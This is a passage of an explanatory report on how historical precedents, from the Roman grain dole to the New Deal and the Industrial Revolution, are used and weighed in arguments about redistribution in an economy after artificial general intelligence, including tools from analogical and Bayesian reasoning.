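# Weighing historical precedents in arguments about the economy after artificial general intelligence

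## The historical cases cited about an economy run by AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do nearly all the work people now do for pay. In a post-AGI economy, AI and machines do most of the production, and human labour earns only a small share of income. In rich countries, most households live on wages and governments raise much of their revenue from taxes on wages, so a post-AGI economy raises the question of who would receive the income instead, and whether any of it would reach people who own little. It could reach them through redistribution, which moves income or ownership from those who hold it to others by cash transfers, taxes, public services or shares in capital.

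No post-AGI economy has existed, so people who argue about one rely on precedents, which are past cases cited to support claims about the future. These include the free grain that Rome gave its citizens, the enclosure of English common land, the mechanisation of farms and mills, government payments during the COVID-19 pandemic, and countries that depend on oil revenue. People often cite the same precedent for opposite purposes, some to reassure and others to alarm.

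### AI and jobs in late 2026

AI has advanced quickly, but the labour market of late 2026 does not look like the start of a post-AGI economy. US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, against an expected gain of 90,000, yet unemployment fell to 4%, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records from ADP and found no displacement across the economy as a whole. The main warning sign is that by June 2026, employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in the same age group in less exposed work, up from a 15% shortfall in the July 2025 data. This was mostly because employers hired fewer young people, not because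 they dismissed more of them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI is the cause, because the gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before generative AI was widely used, and the ADP sample gives larger gaps than national surveys do.

Other economists doubt the diagnosis or find no sign of trouble in other data. Iscenko and Millet (2026) called the interpretation of the Stanford team's first version flawed. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the monthly US household survey to examine June, July and August 2026, when new graduates look for their first jobs. Unemployment among recent graduates did not spike compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job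 but were not searching added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this broader rate did not increase significantly in 2026 either. These results can be consistent with the payroll figures. If a graduate fails to find work as a programmer and takes a job in a hospital, employment in exposed occupations is lower but unemployment is unchanged.

The French evidence is similar. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France post by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but that total employment did not differ significantly between firms that use AI heavily and other firms. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), by economists at the French Treasury (DG Trésor), concluded that empirical studies cannot yet determine the total effect because too little time has passed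 and firms' use of AI remains modest.

Forecasts of AI's effect on employment vary much more widely than the data. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within five years. An essay of May 2026, *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, compares that warning with a survey of economists by the Forecasting Research Institute, an organisation that studies expert prediction. The economists mostly expected unemployment of around 5%, and only 6% in 2030 and 2050 even if AI progressed rapidly. Under rapid progress, however, their forecasts for the share of adults in the labour force in 2050 ranged from roughly 45% to 65%. They disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how capable AI would become. Testing a model's abilities cannot settle the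 question of its economic effects, which is a large part of why people keep turning to history.

### What the AI companies have proposed

Two of the leading AI companies have published plans for sharing the income from AI. In a paper of October 2025, Anthropic suggested sovereign wealth funds (state-owned investment funds), taxes on computing power, and a programme of "Automation Adjustment Assistance". The last is modelled on a historical precedent, Trade Adjustment Assistance, which the US government created to help workers who had lost their jobs to imports.

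OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, followed on 6 April 2026 with a 13-page paper, which it presented in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) as a set of "intentionally early and exploratory" ideas. The paper looks ahead to superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the smartest people. Allen and VandeHei (2026), in *Axios AM*, listed its main proposals:

- a public wealth fund, with AI companies supplying part of the initial money, that would give every American citizen a stake in AI-driven growth
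- taxes on automated labour, and a shift of the tax base from payrolls towards capital gains and corporate income, since AI could hollow out the payroll revenue that pays for Social Security and other programmes
- trials of a 32-hour working week at full pay
- a safety net that expands automatically when measures of job displacement pass a preset threshold, and contracts when conditions settle

OpenAI left open how the fund would be financed. In *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, Gardels recalls an earlier suggestion by Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, that companies above a certain valuation hand over 2.5% of their market value in shares each year. Gardels favours wide ownership because the richest tenth of Americans hold 93% of equities and would collect most of the gains if income moved from wages to capital.

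In an interview with Allen and VandeHei, Altman called for a new social contract on the scale of the Progressive Era, the period of American reform in the early 1900s, and the New Deal, Franklin Roosevelt's programme during the Great Depression. The wording is Axios's paraphrase, though later writers have quoted it as Altman's own. OpenAI makes the same comparison in its paper, crediting the two reform periods with building the labour protections, safety standards, social safety nets and wider schooling that an industrial economy needed.

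Much of the reaction to OpenAI's paper concerned the company's motives. *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (Goldman, 2026) gathered views from people who work on AI policy. Lucia Velasco of the Inter-American Development Bank described OpenAI as the party with the most at stake in the conversation it was trying to start, but thought the paper deserved serious attention. Soribel Feliz, a former adviser to the US Senate, had heard nearly all of it in the Senate's AI forums of 2023 and 2024, and thought the real gap was between naming solutions and building mechanisms. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, was harsher. He said that changes this large need heavy political work, and that without it the paper was "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism". OpenAI's stake in the debate doesn't make its account of the past wrong, but it chose its own examples,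 and both are periods of successful reform.

### The claims behind the cases

Beneath the proposals and the replies are a few general claims about how economies and governments behave, and each has its favourite cases.

The most familiar argument from history is that new work always appears. Fairlie and Wu quote Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissing talk of AI reducing jobs as "complete nonsense" and arguing that AI expands the demand for labour. Huang cites no history in that remark, but others do. One reader of *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* offered the nail gun, which did not put house framers out of work. Framing became cheaper, and builders took on more construction and more complicated projects. The broader version of the argument rests on the whole record of mechanisation since the eighteenth century. Those who reject it usually accept the record but deny that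 it applies to AGI. The objection in a 2025 essay introducing an anthology on a "new AGI social contract" is that earlier technology mostly made workers more productive, while AGI could replace the worker in almost every occupation that depends on thinking. On that view, the nail gun is the wrong comparison because it still needed a framer to hold it.

A second group concedes the disruption but holds that the gains are eventually shared. OpenAI takes this position with a condition, arguing that past transitions "ultimately created more prosperity" but "required proactive political choices" to spread it. It concludes that democratic societies *can* respond to technological upheaval with ambition. One good example is enough to support that claim, because it is only about what is possible. Showing that such societies usually respond this way, or that they would do so again when most people's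 work has lost its market value, would take much more evidence.

Pessimists claim that people without economic use are neglected. They reason from what may be called labour leverage, the bargaining power people have because employers, armies and tax offices need their work. The cases cited for this claim include the English commoners who lost their land to enclosure, the working horses that engines replaced, and oil states whose rulers have little need of their subjects' taxes. On the fiscal side, the 2025 essay states that income and payroll taxes make up 84% of US federal revenue, and corporate taxes about 9%. If wages shrink, the government depends less on the people who earn them and has less money to help them. The essayist expected wealth to go to a small set of owners rather than to workers, and wages to fall, possibly below what people need to live on. The essayist added that this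 outcome would follow from institutions people chose and can change, a caveat often missing from bleaker uses of these cases.

Others argue that states can pay everyone quickly when they must. The obvious example is the pandemic, when governments sent money to very large numbers of people within weeks. OpenAI's automatic safety net depends on this ability, as does the proposal in *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* for profit-sharing commitments that take effect only if measured unemployment reaches a set level. But the pandemic is much more direct evidence of states' ability to pay than of their willingness to keep paying.

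The remaining claim is that the powerful give way only under pressure. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* makes this case most fully, arguing that the people affected by a disruption have to extract social contracts from the powerful. It cites the New Deal, which Roosevelt's advisers drew up amid strikes and rival mass movements, and the British welfare state, which followed wartime mobilisation and mass labour organisation. The essay therefore expects AI companies' plans to fail, even if the companies are sincere, because a plan that one side writes before the other has organised is "a settlement offer from one party to a negotiation" that has not begun. It argues that the companies would do better to publish data on how AI is changing work, so that the people affected can bargain from knowledge later. Both of the essay's main examples ended in a settlement, so they don't show how often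 similar pressure failed.

### The same case on both sides

Writers thus draw two incompatible lessons from the New Deal. OpenAI cites it as a reason to think that a society can plan its way through a technological upheaval, starting with a paper like OpenAI's own. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* cites it as a reason to think that such a paper cannot work. Nicastro (2026), in *Sam Altman's (Not So) New Deal for Superintelligent AI*, written for the libertarian magazine Reason, welcomes the plan's deregulatory parts but rejects its central planning and redistribution, and describes OpenAI's "New Deal" as full of old ideas that have already failed. These writers can agree on what Congress passed in the 1930s, but they differ over why it passed and whether it did any good.

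Writers also draw different lessons from the Industrial Revolution. OpenAI cites it as a transition that ended in greater prosperity and a modernised social contract. The 2025 essayist cites the Engels' pause, the decades in which British output per head grew while working-class wages stagnated, and warns of another. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* treats the Industrial Revolution as the closest parallel to what the AI companies predict, an economy that grows while people lose their work, and points out that the political adjustment took most of a century and involved revolutions and near-revolutions. All three accounts could be accurate because they cover different periods, and the eventual gains would have been little comfort to a weaver who died in 1830.

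Writers can also use precedents to argue against alarm itself. The same May 2026 essay opens with Roosevelt's wartime warning that hungry and jobless people are what dictatorships are made of. It closes with the "population bomb", the overpopulation catastrophe that educated people in the 1960s were sure would define the age. It did not, and the essayist takes this as a reason not to base policy on a disaster that has yet to happen.

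Some comparisons get the past wrong. The 2025 essay on a new social contract began from a "centuries-old implicit bargain" in which people contribute labour and in return gain income, security and a stake in the economy. A reader objected that the bargain was not centuries old. The United States abolished slavery only in the 1860s, indentured servitude was common in North America and elsewhere, and well into the twentieth century Ford's management and security men used violence against union organisers, killing at least one worker. The essayist agreed that the history was far more complicated and uglier than the essay had described. If wage earners have had security and a real stake in growth for only a few generations, and only in some countries, then AI would be ending a recent and unusual arrangement. A pessimist can conclude that such an arrangement is easily lost, while an optimist can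 point out that people have built one from very little before.

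## What makes a historical case evidence

An accurate account of the past is evidence about the future only if an argument connects the two, as the rival lessons from the New Deal show. Philosophers call this an argument by analogy, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* gives its usual form. A source case resembles a target case in certain known respects and has some further feature, so the arguer concludes that the target case plausibly has that feature too. In the debate about AGI, the source case might be the mechanisation of British mills, the target case a post-AGI economy, and the further feature whatever the arguer hopes for or fears, such as an eventual rise in wages.

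### Likeness and cause

In 1966 the philosopher of science Mary Hesse proposed laying out arguments by analogy as a table with one column for each case. Horizontal relations are similarities between the cases. Vertical relations connect facts within one case, usually as cause and effect. The nail gun comparison fits this layout well.

| | House framing after the nail gun | Paid work after AGI |
|---|---|---|
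| What the technology does | Drives nails faster than a hammer | Does nearly all the tasks people are paid for |
| Prices | Framing gets cheaper | Many goods and services get cheaper |
| Demand | Builders take on more projects | Customers probably buy more |
| Who does the extra work | Framers, because each gun needs one | Mostly AI and machines |
| Further feature | Framers keep their jobs | Do people keep their jobs? |

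Framers kept their jobs because the extra houses needed framers, and the two cases differ on that point. They are similar in technology, prices and demand, and these similarities make the comparison appealing.

A likeness between two cases supports a prediction only if it makes the predicted outcome more likely. In 1785 Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have inhabitants because, like Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. The likenesses were real, but Reid had no evidence that any of them made life possible on Earth. An extra likeness can even weaken an argument. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars was warmer 3.5 billion years ago, and so less like Antarctica, but it was more likely to support life then because cold hinders life. Similarly, the more workers AI displaces, the more it resembles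 the mechanisation of the first factories, but displacement tends to push wages down, so this likeness weakens the argument that wages will rise as they eventually did after industrialisation.

Hesse therefore required that the known similarities be causally related to the further feature in the source case, and that no essential part of that causal story be known to fail in the target. Physicists once modelled heat conduction on fluid flow. In Hesse's view, the analogy became unacceptable when they discovered that heat is not conserved, because conservation is central to how fluids behave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that both rules are slightly too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning because lightning shared a dozen properties with laboratory electricity, although no known cause connected those properties with attraction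 to points. Which parts are essential also depends on the conclusion the arguer wants to draw.

Paul Bartha, another philosopher, kept the core of Hesse's idea in 2010 but began from the vertical relations. On Bartha's account, an arguer first states exactly what connects the known facts in the source case to the further feature. This shows which facts the connection depends on, and the arguer then checks whether any of them is missing in the target case. In the nail gun argument, the missing fact is that more work takes more workers. Someone who likes the nail gun comparison can reply that AI will always leave some tasks undone and that people will move into them. That reply is reasonable, and it improves the dispute because the two sides are now arguing about which work AI will leave to people instead of whether AI is like a nail gun.

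Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026), in *AI is (not) the new*, object to "gestalt analogies", such as calling AI the new printing press or the new electricity, which suggest the size of a change without identifying the property on which the comparison rests. They separate structural consequences, which follow from how a technology works, from contingent ones, which depend on institutions and choices. Printing made thousands of identical copies possible wherever people used it, but the fracture of the Catholic Church also depended on movements to translate texts into everyday languages and on the protection of local princes. Redistribution is almost always a contingent consequence. Power looms could make cloth cheaper in any country that adopted them, but they did not determine who would receive the savings.

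*AI and the Economy* (September 2026) uses precedent loosely. It argues from earlier general-purpose technologies, meaning those with uses across the whole economy, that AI will probably follow the historical pattern. It adds that growth may strengthen governments' finances and pay for more public goods, which is doubtful while governments rely so heavily on taxing wages. The essay also grants that the outcome will depend on institutions and policy. If so, the earlier technologies are weak evidence of how AI will affect the economy.

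### How far one case should move a belief

A causal link makes a precedent relevant, but how much it should change anyone's mind depends on probability. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio, the probability of an observation if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 favours the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 leaves belief unchanged. Multiplying the odds on the claim before the evidence by this ratio gives the odds after the evidence. *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing* (Fairfield and Charman, 2017) explains how to use the ratio on single historical cases.

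Suppose the claim is that societies usually end up sharing the gains from new technology, and a historian describes a country that did. Such a story might have a probability of 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.6 if it is false, because some countries will share the gains even where there is no general tendency. The odds on the claim should then be multiplied by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, so one honest, favourable story should move people a little. Someone who gave the claim a 50% chance, or odds of 1 to 1, should now have odds of 1.5 to 1, or 60%. A sceptic who began at 20% should rise to about 27%, and an optimist at 80% to about 86%.

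The likelihood ratio depends on which alternative a claim is compared with, so Fairfield and Charman insist on naming the rival explanations. In their example, police find a suspect's glove at a murder scene. The glove is much weaker evidence against its owner if the only other suspect is the owner's bitter ex-spouse, who could have planted it, than if the only other suspect is a stranger. Now take two explanations of why a country shared its gains. One is that voters demanded it, and the other is that employers and armies needed workers and had to keep them content. Both make the sharing about equally probable, so the ratio between them is close to 1 and the sharing gives little reason to prefer either. Yet they have very different implications for AGI, since a post-AGI economy could still have voters but would need workers much less. To choose between them, a historian would need another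 kind of observation, for example whether redistribution also came where people had votes but little power to strike.

Nobody can measure probabilities like 0.9 and 0.6 for a historical case, and Fairfield and Charman accept that such numbers are quite arbitrary. They suggest reporting the ratio and letting readers supply their own starting beliefs. They also see the numbers as a way to find where two scholars disagree, which can be useful even if neither trusts the final figure.

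The calculation so far assumes that the historian did not choose the country for its happy ending. Suppose instead that an advocate searches several countries and reports one that fits. Assume that the same probabilities apply to each country and that no country influences another. With two countries to choose from, the advocate will find at least one happy ending 99% of the time if the claim is true and 84% of the time if it is false. The ratio falls to about 1.18, and a belief of 50% rises only to 54%. With three countries, the ratio is 1.07. With ten, it is 1.0001, because the advocate is almost certain to find a suitable story whether or not the claim is true. A listener then learns practically nothing about the claim from the story, even if it is accurate in every detail.

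In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, reprinted on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky (2007) makes the same point with a coin that lands on one side two-thirds of the time, though nobody knows which side. A speaker flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. If the speaker picked those three flips before seeing the results, the chance that the coin favours heads is 8 in 9. If the speaker is reporting every head, the other seven flips were tails and the chance is 1 in 17, even though the listener hears the same words. In the same way, three accounts of successful redistribution can support a claim or undermine it, depending on how many failures the speaker left out.

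Selecting examples to support a claim weakens them as evidence but does not always make them worthless. *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero* (dkl9, 2023) points out that making a convincing case is hard enough that an arguer with ordinary resources will fail for many false claims. A good case is therefore still some evidence when good cases are scarce. If a determined advocate can search all of recorded history and finds only a feeble example, the listener also has some reason to doubt the claim.

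### How officials have used analogies

Much of the research on how people choose precedents concerns American decisions about war. In *Analogies at War*, Khong (1992) examined the 1965 decisions to bomb North Vietnam and then send ground troops, asking whether leaders use analogies to decide or only to justify what they have already decided. Officials compared Vietnam with Korea, where American forces had fought in the 1950s, with the Munich agreement of 1938, in which Britain and France gave way to Hitler, and with Dien Bien Phu, where Vietnamese forces defeated the French in 1954. Khong concluded that these analogies shaped the decisions rather than only justifying them. A reviewer quoted by the bookseller CeDe found the interviews and declassified documents compelling, most notably on how officials rejected options. Another reviewer points out that the same analogies later kept officials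 committed to a wrong decision.

Later work on foreign policy broadly agrees with Khong. The survey *Analogies and Metaphors and Foreign Policy Decision Making* describes analogy as intrinsic to how policymakers think and much more than "cheap talk". According to *The Role of Analogies in Crisis Decision Making*, analogies attract people in a crisis because they shorten the search for information, and people who draw one often underestimate the differences between the two situations. The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* argues that people who reach for historical analogies are typically already motivated reasoners. These claims are compatible. Someone may reason sincerely from a precedent that came to mind because it suited a prior commitment, so an AI executive's or a union leader's sincerity is little evidence that they chose their examples well.

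Vietnam itself then became a precedent, with two conflicting lessons. *Afghanistanization* (Hornstein, 2021) describes the "Vietnam syndrome", a warning against foreign intervention, and what Khong called the "massive force syndrome", the advice to use overwhelming force from the start. Hornstein finds both at work in Barack Obama's presidency, first when Obama sent more troops to Afghanistan and later when he cut American losses there. The administration could not tell from the Vietnam War which lesson to apply.

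Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who taught officials at Harvard how to use history, proposed a set of routine checks in *Thinking in Time* (1986), which Donato (2024) summarises in *A Framework for Foresight*. Decision-makers should list what they know, what is unclear and what they are presuming. When someone offers an analogy, they should write down the likenesses and differences, and May advised further discussion if a group could not find at least three of each. They should place bets and state odds on the outcomes they expect. They should also ask "Alexander's question", which is what new evidence would change a presumption. In the argument about AGI, both people who say that new work always appears and people who say that it won't could be asked what employment figures would change their minds.

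Neustadt and May's model of good practice is the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when John F. Kennedy and his advisers used few analogies and examined the ones they did use. Donato writes that a comparison with Japan's surprise attack on Pearl Harbor persuaded Kennedy against a hasty air strike, while Garzon (2023), in *Book Review of Thinking Time*, writes that the advisers promptly dismissed it. Garzon also repeats an earlier reviewer's complaint that the book never compares its cases systematically. The evidence that the checks improve decisions is therefore thin. One carefully handled crisis that ended well cannot show that the care produced the outcome, and Donato concedes that it would be simplistic to say so. The checks are still worth having because they take little effort and make people state their assumptions.

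### Old cases of the right size

Researchers often look for precedents in the recent past, reasonably, because fewer background conditions have changed since then. Schneider and Vipond (2023), in *The Past and Future of Work*, argue that this preference can mislead when the subject is automation. Large changes are rare, so the last few decades may contain no shock of the right size, and a comparison with a small shock will give a poor projection however good the data. They imagine an economist in 1750 who, even with excellent data on the recent past and the statistical tools of the 2020s, could not have predicted the next hundred years.

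One proposed precedent for AI is the First Industrial Revolution, from about 1750 to 1850, which may have displaced workers on a scale unmatched since. Its machines replaced human muscle and dexterity, much as AI developers now aim to replace human thought, whereas the early digital technologies that spread from about 1970 mainly helped workers do their jobs. Historians can also trace the effects of an old technology to their end, including what became of displaced workers and their families, while the effects of recent technology are still unfolding and are hard to separate from those of foreign trade and offshoring.

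Schneider and Vipond complain that popular books on automation usually include one brief, comforting chapter on history, in which some workers lose their jobs, new jobs appear, and by the mid-nineteenth century most people are better off. They argue that these chapters leave out the lasting damage to workers, families and regions, so readers expect a smoother future than the past supports.

Choosing cases by size has drawbacks, though. If large shocks are rare, there may be only one or two to learn from, which is too few to show how often such shocks end well. Older cases also tend to have worse records. Schneider and Vipond note that little comprehensive information on occupations survives from before the mid-nineteenth century. Shocks of similar size can also have different causes. When machines replaced muscle, people could still sell their judgement, literacy and skill at minding the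 machines, but AGI would compete with them in all of these. The First Industrial Revolution may be the best available guide to how displaced workers fare in the first decades, but a poor guide to whether wages recover afterwards.

### The case against analogies

Some critics would stop using analogies as arguments about AI altogether. They object that speakers choose a comparison for the picture it evokes, not because of anything known about AI. Someone who likens an AI to a chimpanzee that people raise from infancy, and that may attack them once it is grown, could as easily have chosen a golden retriever. The audience, they say, is left with a vivid picture and no model behind it. The objection applies equally to economic precedents, such as comparing future workers with redundant horses or with house framers. *AI Behavioral Science* (2025) warns that people may extrapolate too far from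 one sector or institution to another, as they did with earlier technological shocks, and calls for principled models of the mechanisms involved.

That advice is sound but incomplete, because nobody can observe a post-AGI economy and a model of one has to get its assumptions from somewhere. A forecaster who claims only to extend current trends has also chosen a period of history as a guide. The critics usually allow one use of past cases, which is to collect all the similar ones, regardless of how they ended, and count the outcomes.

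Analogies can also be useful without supporting a forecast. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology, a comparison many people reject because a weapon and a general-purpose technology are so different. The review found that researchers often used the comparison in ways that do not need a close likeness. They used it to describe rivalry between states, to warn about plans that had failed, and to make bold proposals discussable, such as the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy, which the United States put to the United Nations in 1946 and the Soviet Union rejected. Differences could be informative too, as when researchers worked out why inspectors who can track uranium would struggle to track software. Several of these researchers also admit limits, including that we cannot directly observe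 what would otherwise have happened and that a single case is a sample of one.

The online post *analogy bank for ai safety* similarly distinguishes examples that show a kind of thing exists from arguments by analogy. The example of cigarettes is enough to prove to a doubter that a technology can do more harm than good. Likewise, a single case of successful redistribution or mass neglect shows only that such a thing is possible.

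### Four questions for a precedent

The following test is this report's own synthesis of the work above. Its questions about facts draw on Neustadt and May, those about causes on Hesse and Bartha, and those about the choice of case on the arithmetic of selection. Each question comes with the answer that would make a reassuring precedent comforting but not evidence. The same answer would also rule out a frightening precedent as evidence.

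1. Is the record sound? A precedent is only comforting if its sources would read much the same whether or not the events happened as described, perhaps because the witnesses wanted to flatter a ruler or discredit the poor. Historians have raised this doubt about the official account of Speenhamland, an English system of poor relief.

2. Did the named cause do the work? If the country would have redistributed anyway, the story offers no reason to expect the cause to work again. The usual way to find out is to compare the case with similar ones where the cause was absent, by methods that go back to John Stuart Mill.

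3. Would that cause still operate? Every cause has scope conditions, the circumstances that must hold for it to have its usual effect. If people won a share of the gains through labour leverage, then a precedent from that period gives little assurance about an economy that hardly needs their work.

4. Did someone pick the case for its outcome? A precedent is comfort if the person citing it went looking for a good ending and cannot say how many bad ones turned up on the way. The safeguard is to settle on the whole set of similar cases, which forecasters call a reference class, before finding out how any of them ended.

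## Written testimony and the Roman grain dole

The Roman grain dole is the oldest of the common precedents for a post-AGI economy, and its record is thin. From 123 BC the Roman state sold cheap grain to citizens in the city of Rome, and from 58 BC it gave the grain away. Historians have no continuous official accounts and depend mostly on histories, biographies, speeches and a satire, which well-off men wrote for readers like themselves, often generations after the events.

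### How the dole worked

Gaius Gracchus introduced the scheme as tribune, an elected official who could propose laws to the people. The state was to sell grain at 6⅓ asses (small bronze coins) per modius (about 8.7 litres) and build granaries to store it. Magistrates had sold grain cheaply before, but not regularly. Garnsey and Rathbone (1985), in *The Background to the Grain Law of Gaius Gracchus*, connect the law with two decades of trouble over food. Rome had a shortage in 142 BC and crowds angry about prices in 138, and in 129 an official had to look for wheat as far away as Thessaly in Greece. Gracchus had also served with the army in Sardinia, where war was disrupting one of the provinces that fed Rome. Garnsey and Rathbone think the law's main achievement was a predictable supply, and they do not call it a dole, because people still had to pay.

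Appian, a Greek historian of the second century AD, wrote that the grain was free from the start. The historian Bret Devereaux calls this an anachronism in *Collections* (2025), an essay series on the history blog ACOUP. The odd price of 6⅓ asses a modius may come from a round one, since five modii cost almost exactly two denarii, the main silver coin. That is about 1.6 sesterces a modius. Devereaux gives a little over 2.5, which he calls cheap but not absurdly so, but he seems to have used an older exchange rate between the as and the sestertius. Nobody knows the market price in the 120s BC, so the size of the subsidy is a guess with either figure.

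Eligibility for the dole depended on citizenship, not poverty. The orator and politician Cicero told a story about Lucius Calpurnius Piso, who had led the opposition to Gracchus's bill and then came to collect a share of what he regarded as his own property. Historians infer from later practice that recipients had to live in Rome, that freed slaves qualified, and that boys could collect from the age of 14. Foreigners did not qualify, and during one severe shortage the emperor Augustus expelled them from the city, except for doctors and teachers.

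Politicians fought over the scheme for decades. Marcus Octavius replaced Gracchus's law with a more modest one, and the dictator Sulla ended the distributions, but later governments restored them. In the winter of 63–62 BC the conservative senator Marcus Cato persuaded the senate to include more of the poor. The tribune Publius Clodius abolished the charge for the grain in 58 BC. Julius Caesar then cut the roll by more than half and had officials fill places only as recipients died. Augustus settled the number of recipients at a level that hardly changed afterwards.

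The usual ration was five modii a month, or 60 a year. Devereaux, in an earlier essay in *Collections*, estimates that a household needed 100 to 200 modii a year, so the dole covered 30% to 60% of a family's grain. The grain came unmilled, and the family had to pay for milling, baking and all other food, probably with wages from casual day labour. Devereaux puts the dole at about a fifth of the city's grain, though that share depends on how much Romans ate. Garnsey and Rathbone allow about 30 modii a person each year, and at that rate 200,000 rations would have met two-fifths of the needs of a million people.

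The provinces supplied most of the grain. Sicily and Sardinia paid a tenth of their harvest as a tithe, and Africa paid tax. Around 70 BC Sicily sent about 3 million modii as tithe and sold Rome another 3.8 million. The purchases were open to abuse, and in a prosecution speech translated on the website Attalus, Cicero accused the governor Verres of rejecting one town's grain and demanding cash instead, after the treasury had already given Verres the money to buy it. Roman citizens had paid no regular land tax since the 160s BC. The dole therefore moved income mainly from conquered people to Roman citizens, and much less from rich Romans to poor ones.

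### What the figures rest on

No ancient author says how many people received Gracchus's grain. The earliest figure, about 40,000 recipients in the 70s BC, is a deduction by the nineteenth-century historian Theodor Mommsen (text on Ellopos). It comes from dividing the monthly total Cicero mentions, about 198,000 modii, by five modii per person.

The numbers for Caesar's reform come from Suetonius's *The Life of Julius Caesar*, written in the second century AD. Plutarch, a Greek biographer of about the same period, gives the same two numbers but mistakes them for a census of the whole people and blames the drop on the civil wars. Without Suetonius, historians might have concluded that 170,000 Romans had died, when that many had only been removed from the grain dole.

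The best figure comes from *The Deeds of the Divine Augustus*, Augustus's autobiographical inscription. It gives a smaller number for the grain list than for a cash gift three years earlier, which went to 320,000 of the city's common people. Augustus had every reason to boast, so he is unlikely to have invented the lower number. The gap also suggests that more than 100,000 citizens in the city were not on the grain list. *Feeding the City*, a set of lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, adds families to the roll and arrives at about half to two-thirds of the city's population, with slaves and recent migrants among those left out.

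| Date | Recipients | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 123 BC | unknown | none |
| 70s BC | about 40,000 | Mommsen's division of one total in Cicero |
| before Caesar's cut | 320,000 | Suetonius, over 150 years later |
| after Caesar's cut | 150,000 | the same passage |
| 2 BC | just over 200,000 | inscription of Augustus |
| under Augustus, with families | 520,000 | modern estimate in MIT OpenCourseWare |

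The cost is harder to establish. Plutarch's *Life of Cato the Younger* gives 1,250 talents a year after Cato's extension, or about 30 million sesterces. Devereaux estimates roughly 60 million a year, compared with well over 400 million for the army under Augustus. Cicero claimed before a jury in 56 BC that Clodius's abolition of the charge for grain had cut state revenue by nearly a fifth, but Clodius had driven him into exile two years before.

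A hostile witness's concessions are usually better evidence than his complaints. Cicero despised Gracchus's grain law and would have complained about it whether or not it did any harm, so his complaints are weak evidence that it did. But he also described Octavius's smaller scheme as tolerable for the state and necessary for the common people. Coming from an opponent, that admission is better evidence that Romans needed the grain than praise from a friend of the Gracchi would be.

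### Bread and circuses

The phrase "bread and circuses" comes from the tenth satire of Juvenal, a poet of the early second century AD. The poem is about the foolish things people pray for, and one of its examples is Sejanus, who ran Rome for the emperor Tiberius until Tiberius had him killed in AD 31. A crowd celebrates as Sejanus's statues go into the furnace. Juvenal remarks that the same people would have hailed Sejanus as emperor within the hour if Tiberius had fallen. He adds that they once gave out high office and legions, and now anxiously want only bread and circuses, meaning the grain dole and the chariot races.

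When Juvenal wrote of "bread and circuses", he was complaining that citizens no longer took an interest in public affairs. Modern speakers usually mean that rulers bribed the Romans out of their freedom, but Devereaux points out that readers added the bribery themselves. In the poem, the people first lose the votes they used to sell, and only then stop caring. About thirty lines later, Juvenal blames a man who broke the Romans and subjected them to the whip. He doesn't name the man, who must be Caesar or Augustus.

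The dates don't support the bribery story either. Caesar, who did more than anyone to destroy the republic, halved the number of people on the dole, and Augustus kept it well below its peak. Devereaux thinks the Romans accepted one-man rule because the civil wars of 91 to 31 BC had exhausted them. That is a judgement about motives, which no source can prove, but the wars were at least a large enough cause to explain the change.

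### Slave estates and displaced farmers

In another popular story, rich Romans took over small farms and worked them with slaves, the farmers drifted to the city, and the dole kept them quiet. This story appeals to people arguing about AGI because the slaves can stand for machines.

The account of the land comes from ancient authors. Appian writes that the rich took over most of the public land and added their neighbours' farms "partly by purchase and partly by force", in the translation in Perseids' *Civil Wars*. Plutarch, in *Life of Tiberius Gracchus*, describes an Italy short of free men and full of gangs of foreign slaves. Tiberius, Gaius's elder brother, tried to reverse this as tribune in 133 BC with a law that reclaimed public land above a set limit and gave it to poor citizens in small plots. Modern historians long accepted this account and added that extended campaigns abroad had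 ruined many farms while their owners were away.

Many historians now think Tiberius misread the evidence, as ACOUP's *Collections* explains. Romans in the 130s BC could see that the census was counting fewer men fit for conscription and that Rome was filling with landless people. But citizens reported their own property to the census, and a farmer who understated it could avoid being sent to an unpopular war in Spain. Archaeological surveys have since found growing towns and newly cultivated land, which suggests that the population was rising. Fewer men were dying in war after 168 BC, so more younger sons survived than small farms could support, and they went to Rome for paid work. Large slave estates spread mostly in the first century BC and later.

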